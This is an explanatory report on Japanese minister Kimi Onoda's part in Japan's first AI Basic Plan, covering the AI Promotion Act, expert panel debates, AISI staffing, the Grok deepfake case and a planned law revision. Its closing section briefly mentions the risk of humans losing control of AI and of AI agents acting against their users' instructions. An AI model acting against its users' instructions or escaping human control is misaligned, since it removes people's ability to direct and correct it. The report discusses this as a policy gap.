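# Kimi Onoda's statements on Japan's first AI Basic Plan

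## What is the AI Basic Plan, and what was Onoda's part in it?

Japan's AI Basic Plan is the national government's overall plan for developing, using and governing artificial intelligence. The Cabinet adopted the first plan on 23 December 2025 (Jiji Press, *Japan Govt Adopts 1st Basic Plan on AI*, 2025) and a second on 14 July 2026. The first plan's goal, in the official English, is to make Japan the world's most AI-friendly country, or more literally the country where AI is easiest to develop and use. Some web pages wrongly date the adoption to February 2026, but Jiji Press filed its report on the day of the Cabinet meeting, and the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2026) also gives the December date.

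Kimi Onoda, an upper house member from the ruling Liberal Democratic Party, had been the minister for AI strategy for nine weeks when the Cabinet adopted the first plan. Much of the plan's shape was set before Onoda took the post, and a law that parliament had passed in the spring required a plan.

### The law behind the plan

The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed the AI Promotion Act (Act No. 53 of 2025, also called the AI Act in official translations) in May 2025. Parts of it took effect when the government promulgated it on 4 June, and the rest took effect on 1 September. The Cabinet Office (内閣府), on its page about the law, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律（ＡＩ法）*, gives two reasons for it: Japan was behind in developing and using AI, and many people in Japan were anxious about the risks.

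The Act is short. Keita Nakayama of Waseda University counts 28 articles and two supplementary provisions, and classes it as a "basic law", meaning one that lays down principles and responsibilities and leaves most of the detail for later. Article 1, as Nakayama (2025) quotes it in *AI技術をめぐる日本の科学技術法政策の動向と本質的課題*, starts from the premise that AI is a foundation for Japan's economy and society. The purpose that follows is to promote AI research, development and use "comprehensively and systematically", and so to improve people's lives and the economy. That is the language of promotion. Concern about misuse comes in through Article 3, which has four principles:

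- Japan should keep the ability to do its own AI research and development, and make its AI industry more competitive.
- Policy should cover every stage from basic research to everyday use.
- Development and use should be transparent enough to keep them proper.
- Japan should take a leading part in international cooperation.

The Act places most of its duties on the state. Businesses, including anyone who develops, supplies or uses AI commercially, must cooperate with government measures and try to use AI actively. The Act has no penalties. Article 16 lets the government study AI and its problems and give companies guidance and advice.

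Nakayama accepts that this light-touch approach protects Japanese competitiveness, but suspects it has drawbacks. Companies unsure what is legal may hold back, so the lack of firm rules could slow the innovation it was meant to protect. The Act also does not settle who is liable when an AI product injures someone. Because the Act specifies so little, much of the actual policy is set in the plan.

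Article 18 of the Act requires the plan. The Cabinet Office's first outline, *人工知能基本計画骨子（たたき台）*, cites the article's first paragraph as the legal basis and uses the Act's terms in its chapter titles. The chapters cover, in order, the overall vision, the basic policies, the measures that the government should take "comprehensively and systematically", and the arrangements for carrying them out. The last chapter includes a commitment to revise the plan every year for the time being, because AI changes so fast. That commitment is why a second plan followed the first within seven months.

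### Who drafts, who advises, who decides

The AI Strategic Headquarters draws up the plan. It consists of all Cabinet ministers and is chaired by the prime minister, so the same people approve a draft there and later adopt it as the Cabinet. The Expert Panel, which has an advisory role, had 16 members at its first meeting, including university researchers, two practising lawyers, executives from companies such as Sony, NEC and the start-up Sakana AI, and the head of Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI), which evaluates the safety of AI systems. The members elected Yutaka Matsuo, a professor of engineering at the University of Tokyo, as chair. The Guideline is a separate, non-binding document under Article 13 of the Act, which officials drafted alongside the first plan. It is meant to encourage developers and users of AI to take voluntary steps towards proper development and use. Minoru Kiuchi's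 slides, *日本の最新の科学技術政策* (城内, 2025), link the Guideline to the Hiroshima AI Process, an international framework for AI governance that Japan led.

The road from the Act to the first plan took about seven months:

- **May 2025:** the Diet passes the AI Promotion Act.
- **4 June:** the government promulgates the Act, and parts of it take effect.
- **1 September:** the rest of the Act takes effect, and the Headquarters comes into being.
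- **12 September:** the Headquarters meets for the first time and discusses an outline of the plan.
- **19 September:** the Expert Panel meets for the first time.
- **21 October:** Sanae Takaichi becomes prime minister, and Onoda takes over AI strategy from Kiuchi.
- **4 November:** the Expert Panel holds its second meeting, the first with Onoda.
- **5 December:** the Expert Panel holds its third meeting.
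- **19 December:** the Headquarters approves the draft plan and the Guideline.
- **23 December:** the Cabinet adopts the plan.

### What Onoda inherited

Kiuchi, Japan's first minister for AI strategy, did the groundwork for the plan under Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba. On 2 June 2025, days after the Act passed, he and Ishiba were already discussing the next steps with an older advisory body that Matsuo also chaired, according to the Cabinet Office's *第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2025). The subtitle of Kiuchi's slides of 30 July, almost three months before Onoda took office, included the phrase about the country where AI is easiest to develop and use. In an interview published in English as JST's *AI Strategic Headquarters launched with Minoru Kiuchi in charge* (2025), he promised the plan and the Guideline "by this winter" and said that preliminary inquiries into AI in recruitment and into sexual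 deepfakes had begun.

At the Headquarters' first meeting, on 12 September, Ishiba told Kiuchi to start drafting around four pillars. The Cabinet Office's minutes, *人工知能戦略本部（第１回）議事概要* (2025), list the pillars as using AI, creating AI, making AI more trustworthy, and working alongside AI. Ishiba argued that the first two reinforce each other, because using AI on real problems improves its performance, which in turn brings more development to Japan.

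The outline put to the ministers that day said Japan had been slow to use AI and was investing little for an economy of its size, as The Japan Times also reported. But it said competition in AI was shifting, which created an opening for a country with high-quality data of its own, especially in "physical AI", which controls robots and other machines in the real world. It called this the moment for a counter-offensive. It also listed risks, from AI systems' factual errors to job losses and cyberattacks, and set out the principle that Japan should promote innovation and respond to risk at the same time. Its examples of measures under the four policies included government offices using AI before they urge others to, AI models that take account of Japanese culture and customs, more data centres, a stronger AISI, and research into how AI affects employment.

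A week later, the Expert Panel discussed this text. The Cabinet Office's summary, *人工知能戦略専門調査会（第１回） 議事概要* (2025), records plenty of support for the direction, but also requests that would be hard to satisfy together. Masaya Mori of the advertising group Hakuhodo DY said private AI investment was about ten times Japan's level in China and about a hundred times in the United States, and wanted Japan to loosen its rules on personal data. Miho Naganuma of NEC asked for an effective system that would not overburden companies. Naoto Ikegai, a law professor, wanted specific codes of conduct for some developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build. Yuko Harayama, who heads an international AI support centre in Tokyo, called for early action to protect teenagers, since some harms to their development might be irreversible. Arisa Ema of the University of Tokyo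 wanted the word "trustworthy" in the national goal itself.

Koichi Hamano, the official in charge of the secretariat, closed the meeting by saying that from the following month the drafters would look more closely at numerical targets, time frames, priorities and the arrangements for carrying out the plan. Drafting was at roughly this stage when the government changed.

The headings show that Onoda did not choose the plan's goal or structure. The Cabinet Office's draft for approval on 19 December, *人工知能基本計画（案）*, has the same four chapter titles as the September outline, and the same four policies in the same order. So does an intermediate version, the Cabinet Office's *人工知能基本計画骨子（案）*. One visible addition since September is a subtitle about reviving Japan through trustworthy AI, although the outline already named trustworthy AI as a strength Japan should develop. Any other changes under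 Onoda would be in the text beneath the headings.

### Onoda's portfolios

AI was one job among several. A newsletter that Onoda (小野田) published in November 2025, *国政報告レポート*, lists these responsibilities:

| Portfolio | Bearing on AI |
|---|---|
| AI strategy | Direct: the AI Basic Plan and the Guideline |
| Economic security | Strong: dependence on foreign AI, supply chains, leaks of key technology |
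| Science and technology policy | Strong: research funding and the use of AI in science |
| Intellectual property strategy | Strong: copyright in training data and in AI output |
| "Cool Japan" strategy (promoting Japanese culture abroad) | Some: AI in anime, manga and games |
| Space policy | Slight |
| Orderly coexistence with foreign nationals | None direct |

Onoda took over most of these posts from Kiuchi. The attendance list for the September meeting shows Kiuchi with all of them except the one on foreign nationals. Combining the posts made practical sense for AI policy, because the Cabinet Office's science and technology secretariat staffs the Expert Panel, and at the Headquarters' first meeting Kiuchi spoke twice, first as the minister for intellectual property and then as the minister for AI. Economic security is the portfolio most likely to have influenced Onoda's approach. It is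 the first policy subject in the newsletter's text of Onoda's inaugural press conference, with a passage on resilient supply chains, leaks of important technology and closer work with allied and like-minded countries.

Onoda held the AI portfolio until a Cabinet reshuffle on 17 September 2026. Takaichi had formed a second Cabinet on 18 February (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, *List of Ministers*, 2026), and Onoda was still AI minister on 10 July, when the Headquarters approved the draft of the second plan (Cabinet Office, *人工知能戦略本部（第５回） 議事概要*, 2026). In the reshuffle, Takaichi gave AI strategy, science and technology, space and intellectual property to the new digital minister, Toshiharu Furukawa. Onoda kept economic security and the policy on foreign nationals, and Takaichi said at a press conference that evening that the change was meant to let Onoda concentrate on those two (Prime Minister's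 Office of Japan, *高市内閣総理大臣記者会見*, 2026).

Other ministers also took on parts of AI policy in the same reshuffle. Ryosei Akazawa, the industry minister, was given a new brief to spread AI through the economy. Hiroshi Nakatsuka, the new minister for regulatory reform, told Jiji Press of plans to remove restrictions on self-driving vehicles (*New Japan Minister Seeks Early Spread of Self-Driving Tech*, 2026). But Furukawa has the central role. *ＡＩ・デジタル改革推進会議* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, records that on 22 October the chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, asked Furukawa to review the AI Promotion Act and related laws and to strengthen AISI further. Onoda's statements on the first plan are therefore those of a former AI minister, and the law behind the plan is under review.

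### The record of what Onoda said

Most of the evidence comes from Japanese official minutes, which are summaries (*gijigaiyō*, or "outline of proceedings") rather than transcripts. At the Headquarters' first meeting, 13 ministers and Ishiba spoke in 20 minutes. The minutes of that meeting put each minister's remarks in quotation marks, followed by a set phrase meaning that the minister spoke along those lines. The Expert Panel's minutes are more condensed, with bullet points under each speaker's name. The minutes are good evidence of the position a minister took but much weaker evidence of the exact words.

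The Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略専門調査会（第２回） 議事概要* (2025) and *人工知能戦略専門調査会（第３回） 議事概要* (2025) list Onoda as attending the Expert Panel meetings of 4 November and 5 December respectively, both before the plan was adopted. The Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略本部（第３回） 議事概要* (2025), which covers the Headquarters meeting of 19 December, summarizes Onoda's opening presentation in a single line stating that Onoda explained the agenda. Other ministers' remarks follow at length and would be easy to misattribute. For example, Yoshimasa Hayashi, the minister for internal affairs, gave that day's warning against relying too heavily on foreign generative AI.

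Ministers also answer questions from reporters and in the Diet, where they have less control over the subject. The minutes of the Headquarters and the Expert Panel do not cover those exchanges. Apart from the inaugural press conference, this report has not checked what Onoda told reporters and the Diet about the plan between October and December 2025. Subjects missing from the minutes may well have come up in those exchanges.

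## What did Onoda say about making Japan the most AI-friendly country?

The minutes of the Expert Panel meetings on 4 November and 5 December 2025, and of the Headquarters meeting on 19 December, do not record Onoda using the phrase "most AI-friendly country". The minutes are condensed and could easily have left it out, and Onoda may have used it with reporters or in the Diet. They do record Onoda arguing, mostly on 4 November, that Japan should invest in trustworthy AI because the investment would reduce national risks and produce growth. The phrase was in the documents that Onoda took over from Kiuchi and brought to adoption.

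### Where the phrase came from

The English wording is older than the plan. Kiuchi (2025) had already promised "the World's Most AI-Friendly Country" in *Japan's Latest Science and Technology Policies*, the English version of the July slides. By September, the Japanese phrase was in the title of the opening chapter of the Cabinet Office's first outline.

Officials also tied the goal to the AI Promotion Act, so a new minister could not easily have dropped it. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications told the Expert Panel on 4 November that the Act aimed at this goal. In a Cabinet Office presentation of 20 November, officials summarized the Act as a legal system that would move Japan towards the goal by being a model for the world, promoting innovation and responding to risk.

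### What "AI-friendly" leaves out

The Japanese phrase, 世界で最もAIを開発・活用しやすい国, means "the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI". "AI-friendly" leaves out both verbs and the idea of ease, so an English reader could take it to mean a country that favors AI companies or promises not to regulate them. The Japanese phrase is about how easily people and organizations can build and use AI, and rules might make that easier or harder.

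Other translators stayed closer to the original. Asia News Network's *Japanese government's AI Basic Plan to promote use of AI* (2025) followed "AI-friendly country" with "for development and utilization". Jiji Press wrote of a country with "the best environment" for both, and Anderson Mori & Tomotsune used the phrase "easiest place in the world".

In opening remarks to the Expert Panel, recorded in the Cabinet Office's minutes of 4 November, Onoda said the plan and the Guideline were the key to removing public anxiety about AI and so to getting people to use it. On that view, managing risk is part of making AI easy to use. According to the minutes of 5 December, Yosuke Okada, who runs the AI company ABEJA, thought that a goal like this inevitably involves a trade-off between promoting innovation and dealing with risk, but that the plan balanced the two very well.

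Arisa Ema told the panel on 4 November that convenience alone was not enough, and that Japan needed to build an international reputation for AI people could trust. The adopted plan partly addresses this. It keeps the goal's wording but makes the pursuit of trustworthy AI the way to reach it.

### The case for investment

On 4 November, Onoda argued that AI is a strategic field and that the government should draw out public and private investment in trustworthy AI and turn the technology into an industry faster. She called this one of the pillars of the Takaichi government's growth strategy and exactly the kind of "crisis-management investment" it was promoting, meaning spending that reduces national risks and also produces growth. She said the economic package that ministers were then preparing would start a large flow of such investment.

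The minutes do not explain why trustworthy AI in particular should attract money. The fuller argument is in the adopted plan, which is available in English as the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025). It builds on the September outline's view that Japan was behind but had an opening, and runs roughly as follows:

1. In AI, research and application are close together, so Japan's low use also holds back development.
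2. The market increasingly values applications built for particular industries, as well as investment in foundation models. Japan's late start on investment therefore matters less than it did.
3. Japan has a very broad industrial base to go with its high-quality data.
4. If Japanese workplaces apply AI to their own problems and share the resulting data, developers can build AI that people trust, and Japan can sell it abroad.

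The risk-reduction half of the case is about dependence on other countries. The drafters wanted Japan to be able to develop and run AI without relying entirely on them, and to reduce its "digital deficit", the amount by which Japan pays more abroad for digital services than it earns from them. This report uses "crisis-management investment" for the term that the official translation gives as "risk management investment".

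The fourth step is the weakest. The plan gives no evidence that customers will choose an AI system because it is more trustworthy, and no estimate of the return on the investment. It lists tools for attracting money, including tax breaks and Japan's economic security law, but gives no overall sum. Shinnosuke Fukuoka, a practising lawyer on the panel, had asked on 4 November for an amount and a period to make the plan more credible.

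Other members broadly supported investing but disagreed about what to invest in. Kunihiro Tanaka of the cloud company Sakura Internet said Japan had plenty of idle money and should build an AI industry instead of treating AI as a way to cut costs. Hiroaki Kitano of Sony thought Japan could not match other countries' spending in cyberspace and should compete where it was already strong, in robotics and supply chains. Yuko Harayama also advised against a simple spending race with the United States and China. Ren Ito of Sakana AI saw an opportunity in building new models from existing ones, which depends less on scale, but said this would still take a lot of investment and room for trial and error.

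### The plan's four directions

The first plan divides its measures into the four policies Ishiba set in September. The table lists some of the more concrete measures under each.

| Direction | What the plan aims for | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| Use | AI in routine use across society, starting with government | Subsidies for small firms; a bill to amend the personal data law |
| Development | Japanese capacity at every level, from chips to applications | Public purchasing of AI robots; a successor to the Fugaku supercomputer |
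| Governance | Confidence that AI is safe and properly used | The Guideline; technology to identify AI-generated content |
| Social change | Institutions and skills suited to working with AI | Study of who is liable for accidents; retraining by occupation |

Onoda's opening remarks were mainly about the second and third directions. The fourth came up at the end of the meeting, when she told the panel that AI's effects on industry and jobs would require a review of national policy as a whole.

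### The argument over "counter-offensive"

Onoda had also said that investment would speed up Japan's "counter-offensive" (反転攻勢, a turn from defence to attack). The word was already in the September outline, and two members of the panel wanted the government to reconsider it.

Their reasons differed. Ema thought people abroad might misunderstand it, and preferred to use the language of trustworthy AI throughout. Harayama thought "counter-offensive" and another favourite term, 勝ち筋 ("path to victory"), made Japan sound like a country trying to catch up. She considered this a poor way to present Japan when developing countries writing their own AI strategies were looking at it as an alternative to the American and European models.

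The minutes of Onoda's closing remarks contain no reply on this point. The drafts show partial concessions. An undated outline described the changing market as a chance for Japan to "catch up", a phrase removed from a later full draft. In both versions, society was to get into the habit of "trying out AI" as part of the counter-offensive. In the text approved on 19 December, society was instead to use "trustworthy AI", which is closer to what Ema wanted. But both disputed terms remained, and the heading became more forceful, changing from an "opportunity" for a counter-offensive to "now is the time" for one.

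The English translation has "strategic offensive" instead. This removes the suggestion of lost ground that bothered Harayama, although "offensive" could still cause the kind of misunderstanding that worried Ema. It also gives foreign and Japanese readers different messages.

The word "counter-offensive" was not Onoda's own. Yutaka Matsuo, the panel's chair, used it on 5 December, and according to the Headquarters minutes of 19 December, Takaichi said the time had come for government and business to launch a counter-offensive together.

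### Should the plan have numerical targets?

The panel also disagreed about numerical targets on 4 November. Masaya Mori wanted targets for AI use in every age group, and suggested making 90% of working documents readable by AI within two years. Miho Naganuma also supported specific figures. Naoto Ikegai wanted figures for safety as well as adoption, with the budgets and staffing of foreign safety institutes as a benchmark for AISI.

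Ema feared that a simple target for AI use would lead organizations to treat use as an end in itself and adopt AI on paper without changing anything. She proposed counting shared examples of successful use. Atsushi Okada, the other practising lawyer, added that targets lead organizations to put resources into whatever is measured, leaving less for important things that are hard to count, and that AI targets go out of date quickly. Okada thought clear deadlines and named responsible bodies mattered with or without numerical targets.

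As a compromise, Fukuoka suggested treating the figures as indicators (KPIs) rather than fixed targets. A government that misses an indicator reviews the policy or the indicator, whereas a missed target leads to arguments about who is to blame.

In closing, Onoda told the members that their points about KPIs were deeply convincing. The members had just disagreed with one another, so her remark did little to resolve their disagreement.

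A month later, on 6 December, Jiji Press' *Japan Aims to Raise Public AI Use to 80 Pct* described a draft that the agency had obtained the day before. The draft set targets of raising the share of the public using AI to 50% at first and eventually to 80%, and of attracting about 1 trillion yen in private investment. Jiji put the share of people who had used generative AI at 26.7% in Japan, 68.8% in the United States and 81.2% in China. To reach 80%, Japan would have had to triple its rate, which would bring it to about China's existing level.

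The Expert Panel met on the day Jiji obtained the draft. Naganuma welcomed the plan's numerical targets, which suggests that members had seen some. Fukuoka now argued against rushing, saying that figures without a basis would damage trust in the policy and that Japan should first compare itself with countries such as Britain, Germany, France and South Korea. Matsuo also preferred careful discussion to setting numbers hastily, and the panel left final decisions on the text to him.

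None of the three reported figures is in the adopted plan. The government promises to set "appropriate benchmarks" and monitor progress against them, a commitment that was missing from the earlier full draft. It also aims for every central government employee to notice an improvement in the quality of their work, and encourages managers to use AI first. Mori had argued for the emphasis on senior staff, but the plan sets no usage rate for them. The plan's one numerical commitment is a safety measure under which the government would immediately increase AISI's staff to about twice the current level.

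The 1 trillion yen in the draft that Jiji saw referred to private investment. It is easily confused with the more than 1 trillion yen of government money that Takaichi promised for AI measures on 19 December. The government left the investment target for a revision in summer 2026.

The ambition behind the usage targets remained after they were removed. At the same Headquarters meeting, Ryosei Akazawa, the industry minister, spoke of helping to build the country with the world's highest rate of AI use. That goal differs from making Japan the country where AI is easiest to use, and it is much easier to check.

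### Farming, the regions and paper archives

In her closing remarks on 4 November, Onoda was more specific about gaps in the plan than about targets. She mentioned the need for AI in farming and the regions, and the problem of records that AI systems cannot read.

Harayama raised the point about farming after noticing that the outline listed Japan's strengths as industry, medicine and research but left out agriculture, a vital industry in many developing countries. The adopted plan's first chapter still lists only those three, though the detailed measures include agriculture, as earlier drafts did. For the regions, the adopted plan adds a commitment to spread good examples of AI use from one local government to others. The documents do not show whether Onoda's remarks influenced this addition.

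Ikegai had proposed making the National Diet Library part of Japan's supply of reliable data for AI. Onoda pointed out that much of the material exists only on paper, and that someone would have to work out how to convert it into a form AI could learn from. Onoda said there were many problems to solve before the data could be used. In the plan, the government commits to making its own data machine-readable and expanding the stock of high-quality Japanese text. The plan assigns both jobs to particular ministries but sets no deadline, and it does not mention paper records or the library.

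## How did Onoda propose to balance promoting AI with managing its risks?

Onoda treated the two aims as largely compatible. She said the plan and the Guideline would remove public anxiety and so get people to use AI, which makes safety a condition of adoption. The main tool she named was a stronger AISI.

### From anxiety to adoption

The argument takes up one bullet point in the Cabinet Office's minutes of 4 November. Spelled out, it has three steps:

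1. People in Japan are anxious about AI, and this keeps them from using it.
2. The government can remove the anxiety with a plan that deals with the risks and a guideline on proper development and use.
3. Once people are less anxious, more of them will use AI.

Public anxiety was one of the two official reasons for the AI Promotion Act. The adopted AI Basic Plan lists the risks of AI and acknowledges that they "understandably cause public anxiety". It says it is essential to identify risks promptly and ensure transparency, fairness and safety, so that people will be willing to try AI. Onoda made a similar point about innovation on 4 November, when she said that safety and security had to improve for trustworthy AI to start a virtuous cycle.

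The weak point is the assumption that people avoid AI mainly because of anxiety. The plan cites no survey on why people in Japan do not use AI. It attributes low use partly to "insufficient understanding of its effects and risks", which could mean that people are afraid of AI or that they do not know what it is for. Shoji Watanabe (2025), in the slides *AIの現状と課題*, gave several causes of Japan's slow uptake, including that people fear malfunctions, that they do not see the benefits, and that the organizations that would use AI employ few IT specialists. Reassurance would address only the fear, though these causes were partly Watanabe's personal views.

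According to 日本時事新聞's *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示 AI法改正の議論や指標づくりへ作業部会* (2026), a news report on the Expert Panel's October 2026 meeting, the rate of generative AI use was 8.9% in health, care and welfare and 12.4% in logistics and transport. These rates may be low because mistakes in these industries can injure people, which makes users cautious. They may also be low because much of the work is physical, and a chatbot has less to offer a care worker or a truck driver.

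On 5 December, less than three weeks before the Cabinet adopted the plan, Naoto Ikegai asked for a broad survey of AI use in Japan that would cover the problems companies and individuals face.

### A stronger AISI

Onoda told the panel that she wanted to strengthen AISI more quickly. The government had set up the institute when Takaichi was minister for science and technology policy. Onoda and AISI's head, Akiko Murakami, had recently attended a meeting between Takaichi and Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models. They discussed how to build an "ecosystem" of trustworthy AI, and Onoda welcomed a memorandum of cooperation between Anthropic and AISI.

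The minutes do not give the memorandum's terms, so they do not show whether AISI would be able to test Anthropic's models before release. A subcommittee of Onoda's party, the Liberal Democratic Party, called for AISI to become a body that developers around the world would ask to evaluate their most advanced models before announcing or releasing them. Its emergency proposal of 19 December, *ＡＩセーフティ・インスティテュート（ＡＩＳＩ）の機能強化に係る緊急提言* (2025), also called for AISI to sign cooperation agreements with the leading developers.

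AISI was too small for such a role. The subcommittee put AISI's staff at 30 and wanted it to reach 60 as a first step, and the plan also promises to double the staff immediately. The plan's benchmark is Britain's AI Security Institute, which has about 200 people and had an initial budget of about £100 million. At the Headquarters meeting on 19 December, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes, Takaichi told Onoda and Ryosei Akazawa, the industry minister, to aim for 200 people at AISI, nearly seven times the existing number, by drawing staff from every ministry, industry and universities. She set no deadline.

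Finding the extra staff would be hard. The subcommittee proposed that every ministry send staff to AISI, that AISI be free to pay more than civil service salaries, and that the Cabinet Office share responsibility for AISI and help fund it. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes of 5 December, Murakami supported doubling the staff but warned that AISI would have to adapt to such fast growth and that the government needed to define AISI's role clearly. Murakami also opposed creating any new organization because so few specialists were available. Yoshihiro Kawahara of the University of Tokyo disagreed and wanted a separate body inside the government to monitor AI policy as a whole.

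Officials from across the government took up the matter on 22 January 2026. The Cabinet Office's *第2回人工知能戦略推進会議幹事会 議事要旨* (2026) lists a presentation by Murakami on AISI's future direction and another on the response to the party's proposal, but gives no staffing figures. In October, the chief cabinet secretary asked Toshiharu Furukawa, Onoda's successor as AI minister, to strengthen AISI further, but the published remarks did not include a number either. Neither document shows whether AISI had reached even 60 people.

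Even a much larger AISI might not have the effect on the public that Onoda hoped for. Most people never hear about technical safety evaluations, and the plan does not explain how AISI's findings would reach people who are nervous about using chatbots.

### What the public told the government

The government consulted the public on outlines of the plan and the Guideline from 21 to 27 November. Onoda summarized the results when she closed the panel's meeting on 5 December:

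| Document | Comments | Main subject, according to Onoda |
|---|---|---|
| AI Basic Plan | 603 | How to reconcile promoting innovation with responding to risk |
| Guideline | 352 | Preventing the spread of false information; protecting intellectual property |

By this account, the balance between innovation and risk was the main concern of those who commented on the plan. Onoda did not tell the panel which way they leaned, but two members did. Murakami saw strong concern about safety and the protection of rights, and Hiroaki Kitano of Sony saw a risk-averse attitude to safety. That fits the government's picture of an anxious public. But respondents to a one-week consultation on a policy outline are not a representative sample, and some of the most worried may be artists and writers who know the technology well.

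Officials brought full drafts of both documents to the same meeting, eight days after the consultation closed, and said they had taken the results into account. The minutes contain no replies to individual comments. In the discussion, the education ministry promised to keep explaining how copyright law applies to AI and to use meetings between AI companies and creators to improve understanding. The government's intellectual property office said it would consider the comments in its own work. Kitano had gone further and asked the government to explain itself fully where policy was still unsettled.

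Because the Guideline affects so many people and businesses, officials opened a second consultation on its full text that day. It ran until 11 December, about a week before the Headquarters approved the final version.

### Is there a trade-off?

Yosuke Okada thought a trade-off was inevitable, even if the plan balanced it well, whereas Onoda assumed that safety and promotion support each other. Both views can be right, depending on the measure. Testing a model before release may reassure users without burdening them, but a reporting duty takes a company's time and money whether or not anybody feels safer.

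The panel disagreed mostly about burdens of the second sort. On 4 November, Miho Naganuma of NEC supported a risk-based approach but warned that excessive regulation could hold back innovation. Where a technical safeguard could reduce a risk, she preferred it to a rule. She also worried about the cost of obligations that existed only in Japan, and wanted the Guideline to be simple and in line with international practice. On reporting, she proposed giving companies credit for "white" information, such as voluntary steps to reduce risk, as well as collecting "black" information about accidents and scandals.

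Ikegai was more concerned about whether anyone would follow the Guideline. He wanted numerical targets for safety, government monitoring of compliance, and more specific guidance and progress reports for AI providers with a large effect on people's lives. In December he suggested linking the Guideline to government purchasing, which would give companies that want public contracts a reason to comply. Arisa Ema also proposed an incentive, something like the investment funds that favor companies with good environmental and social records.

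Ikegai's point matters for Onoda's argument because a voluntary guideline can calm people only if they believe companies follow it, and without monitoring the government has little basis for telling them so. Murakami, who thought the government should strengthen guidelines first and consider changes to the law in parallel, also said the Guideline would be empty theory without concrete measures. In the adopted plan, the government promises to make the Guideline widely known and to encourage voluntary efforts, but makes no specific commitment to check compliance.

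### The Grok case and the limits of the law

If a company ignores the Guideline, the government's main tool under the AI Promotion Act is its power under Article 16 to investigate and give advice that the company can disregard without penalty.

In a Diet exchange about sexual deepfakes on 27 May 2025, Onoda's predecessor, Minoru Kiuchi, said he expected the government to use Article 16 to investigate and advise where existing laws could not easily deal with a case. Those laws include the criminal code and the laws on child pornography and revenge porn. The website 国会まるごとナビ records the exchange in *性的ディープフェイクへAI法でどう対応するか*.

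The government's approach was tested in January 2026, within a month of the plan's adoption, when users of X were making sexualized images of real people with Grok, the platform's built-in AI tool. In *Japan probing Musk's Grok AI service over inappropriate images*, Kaneko (2026) reported for Reuters that Onoda told the press on 16 January that the Cabinet Office had asked X for immediate improvements and had received no response. Onoda said that if nothing changed, the government would promptly examine "all possible options, including legal measures". *Japan Calls on X to Take Measures Against AI-Generated Sexualised Images* (2026), a Kyodo News report carried by Bernama, adds that the Cabinet Office had also asked X to report how it planned to deal with the problem, and might issue guidance under the Act if there was no improvement.

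So the specific next step was guidance that X could legally ignore. Onoda's phrase "legal measures" sounds stronger, but Kaneko quotes no explanation of which law Onoda meant. By then, Malaysia and Indonesia had temporarily blocked access to Grok. Two days before Onoda spoke, xAI, the company behind Grok, said it had stopped users from editing images of real people to put them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. It also said it had blocked users from generating such images in places where they are illegal, but didn't name the places. Because several governments were pressing xAI at once, it would be hard to attribute any later improvement to Japan's request.

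In this case, Onoda used the law by making the request public and leaving open what would follow, which puts pressure on a company that cares about its reputation. The approach depends on cooperation, and Onoda said X had not yet replied.

By late 2026, the government was considering stronger powers. 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026) describes a seven-member working group on the AI law, whose members include Ikegai, Naganuma, Yosuke Okada and Atsushi Okada. At its first meeting, on 28 October, an unnamed member said that voluntary information-gathering under Article 16 worked in some areas but not in others. Another comment was that Article 16 applies only once someone's rights have been violated, which raised the question of whether the state could demand a report when there was only a risk of harm. Kiuchi had told the Diet that Article 16 would cover such cases.

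On 11 November, officials proposed a safety duty for companies that provide AI above a certain level of capability. These companies would also have to report to the state, which could issue recommendations and, if necessary, orders backed by penalties. The duty would apply only to particular risks, and existing laws and guidelines would cover everything else. A week later, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026), an outline limited the penalties to companies that fail to report or disobey an order, and included foreign companies. The outline covers powerful AI that people could misuse for cyberattacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological, nuclear or similar weapons. It would not obviously cover a tool that makes sexualized images. Working group members also raised the old worry about overregulation, warning that companies would hold back if they could not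 tell whether the rules applied to them.

### Copyright, psychological harm and jobs

Onoda named three risks in her closing remarks on 4 November, and each had come up in some form in the panel's discussion.

On copyright, she said the state should consider how to deal with developments abroad, because private companies could not handle the problem alone. Yohei Sadoshima, who runs the creative agency Cork, had made almost the same argument. He said there were many apparent infringements in the content industry, and that American AI companies were shaping the rules through lawsuits while Japanese publishers and studios did little more than raise concerns. According to Bernama, the government had already asked OpenAI directly for improvements in 2025, after its video generator Sora produced videos that closely resembled Japanese anime. The plan promises more transparency, more payment to rights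 holders and a place where they can get advice about infringement. Atsushi Okada had wanted the text to give transparency as much weight as payment.

Onoda listed psychological risks among the issues that the Guideline should address. Kitano had pointed out that young people talk to AI systems every day and could be hurt if a system suddenly refused to respond. Yuko Harayama wanted the plan's list of risks to include dependence, emotional manipulation and effects on mental health. Of these three, the adopted list includes only "excessive dependence".

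Onoda treated jobs as a reason to review national policy as a whole. The September outline listed job losses among the risks of AI, but the adopted plan's list leaves them out. The plan covers employment in its section on social change, where the government promises to study which jobs AI might replace and which it might complement, and to act on the results. Employment is therefore not part of the argument about anxiety, although fear of losing a job is an obvious reason to dislike AI. Masaya Mori of Hakuhodo DY made that connection on 5 December. He wanted the government to describe what each occupation would look like in the AI era, to dispel the fear that AI takes people's work.

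### Loss of human control

Seiichiro Murakami, then the minister for internal affairs, raised a different kind of risk before Onoda took office. At the Headquarters' first meeting, on 12 September 2025, he said that people were warning about the military use of AI in other countries and about humans losing control of it. The Cabinet Office's minutes record that he wanted highly specialized people to examine Japan's strategy in depth.

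The minutes of the Expert Panel's meetings on 4 November and 5 December, and of the Headquarters' meeting on 19 December, do not record Onoda discussing loss of control. These minutes cover only a small part of what Onoda said in office. 日本時事新聞's *小野田紀美経済安保相はどんな人か* (2026), a profile based on Diet records, counts 483 answers that Onoda gave as a minister between November 2025 and October 2026. Of these, 83 were in the upper house's special committee on digital society and AI, where the subject could easily have come up.

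The first plan calls for Japan to adopt AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and to study an economy in which agents trade with one another, but it does not list the possibility that agents might act against their users' instructions. The technical risks it lists are misjudgments, factual errors and inappropriate outputs, and the security risks are those "including cyberattacks". The plan does call for a "human-centered" society and for continuing study of how to divide roles between people and AI. AISI's brief to evaluate models is also broad enough to include tests of whether they stay under human control.

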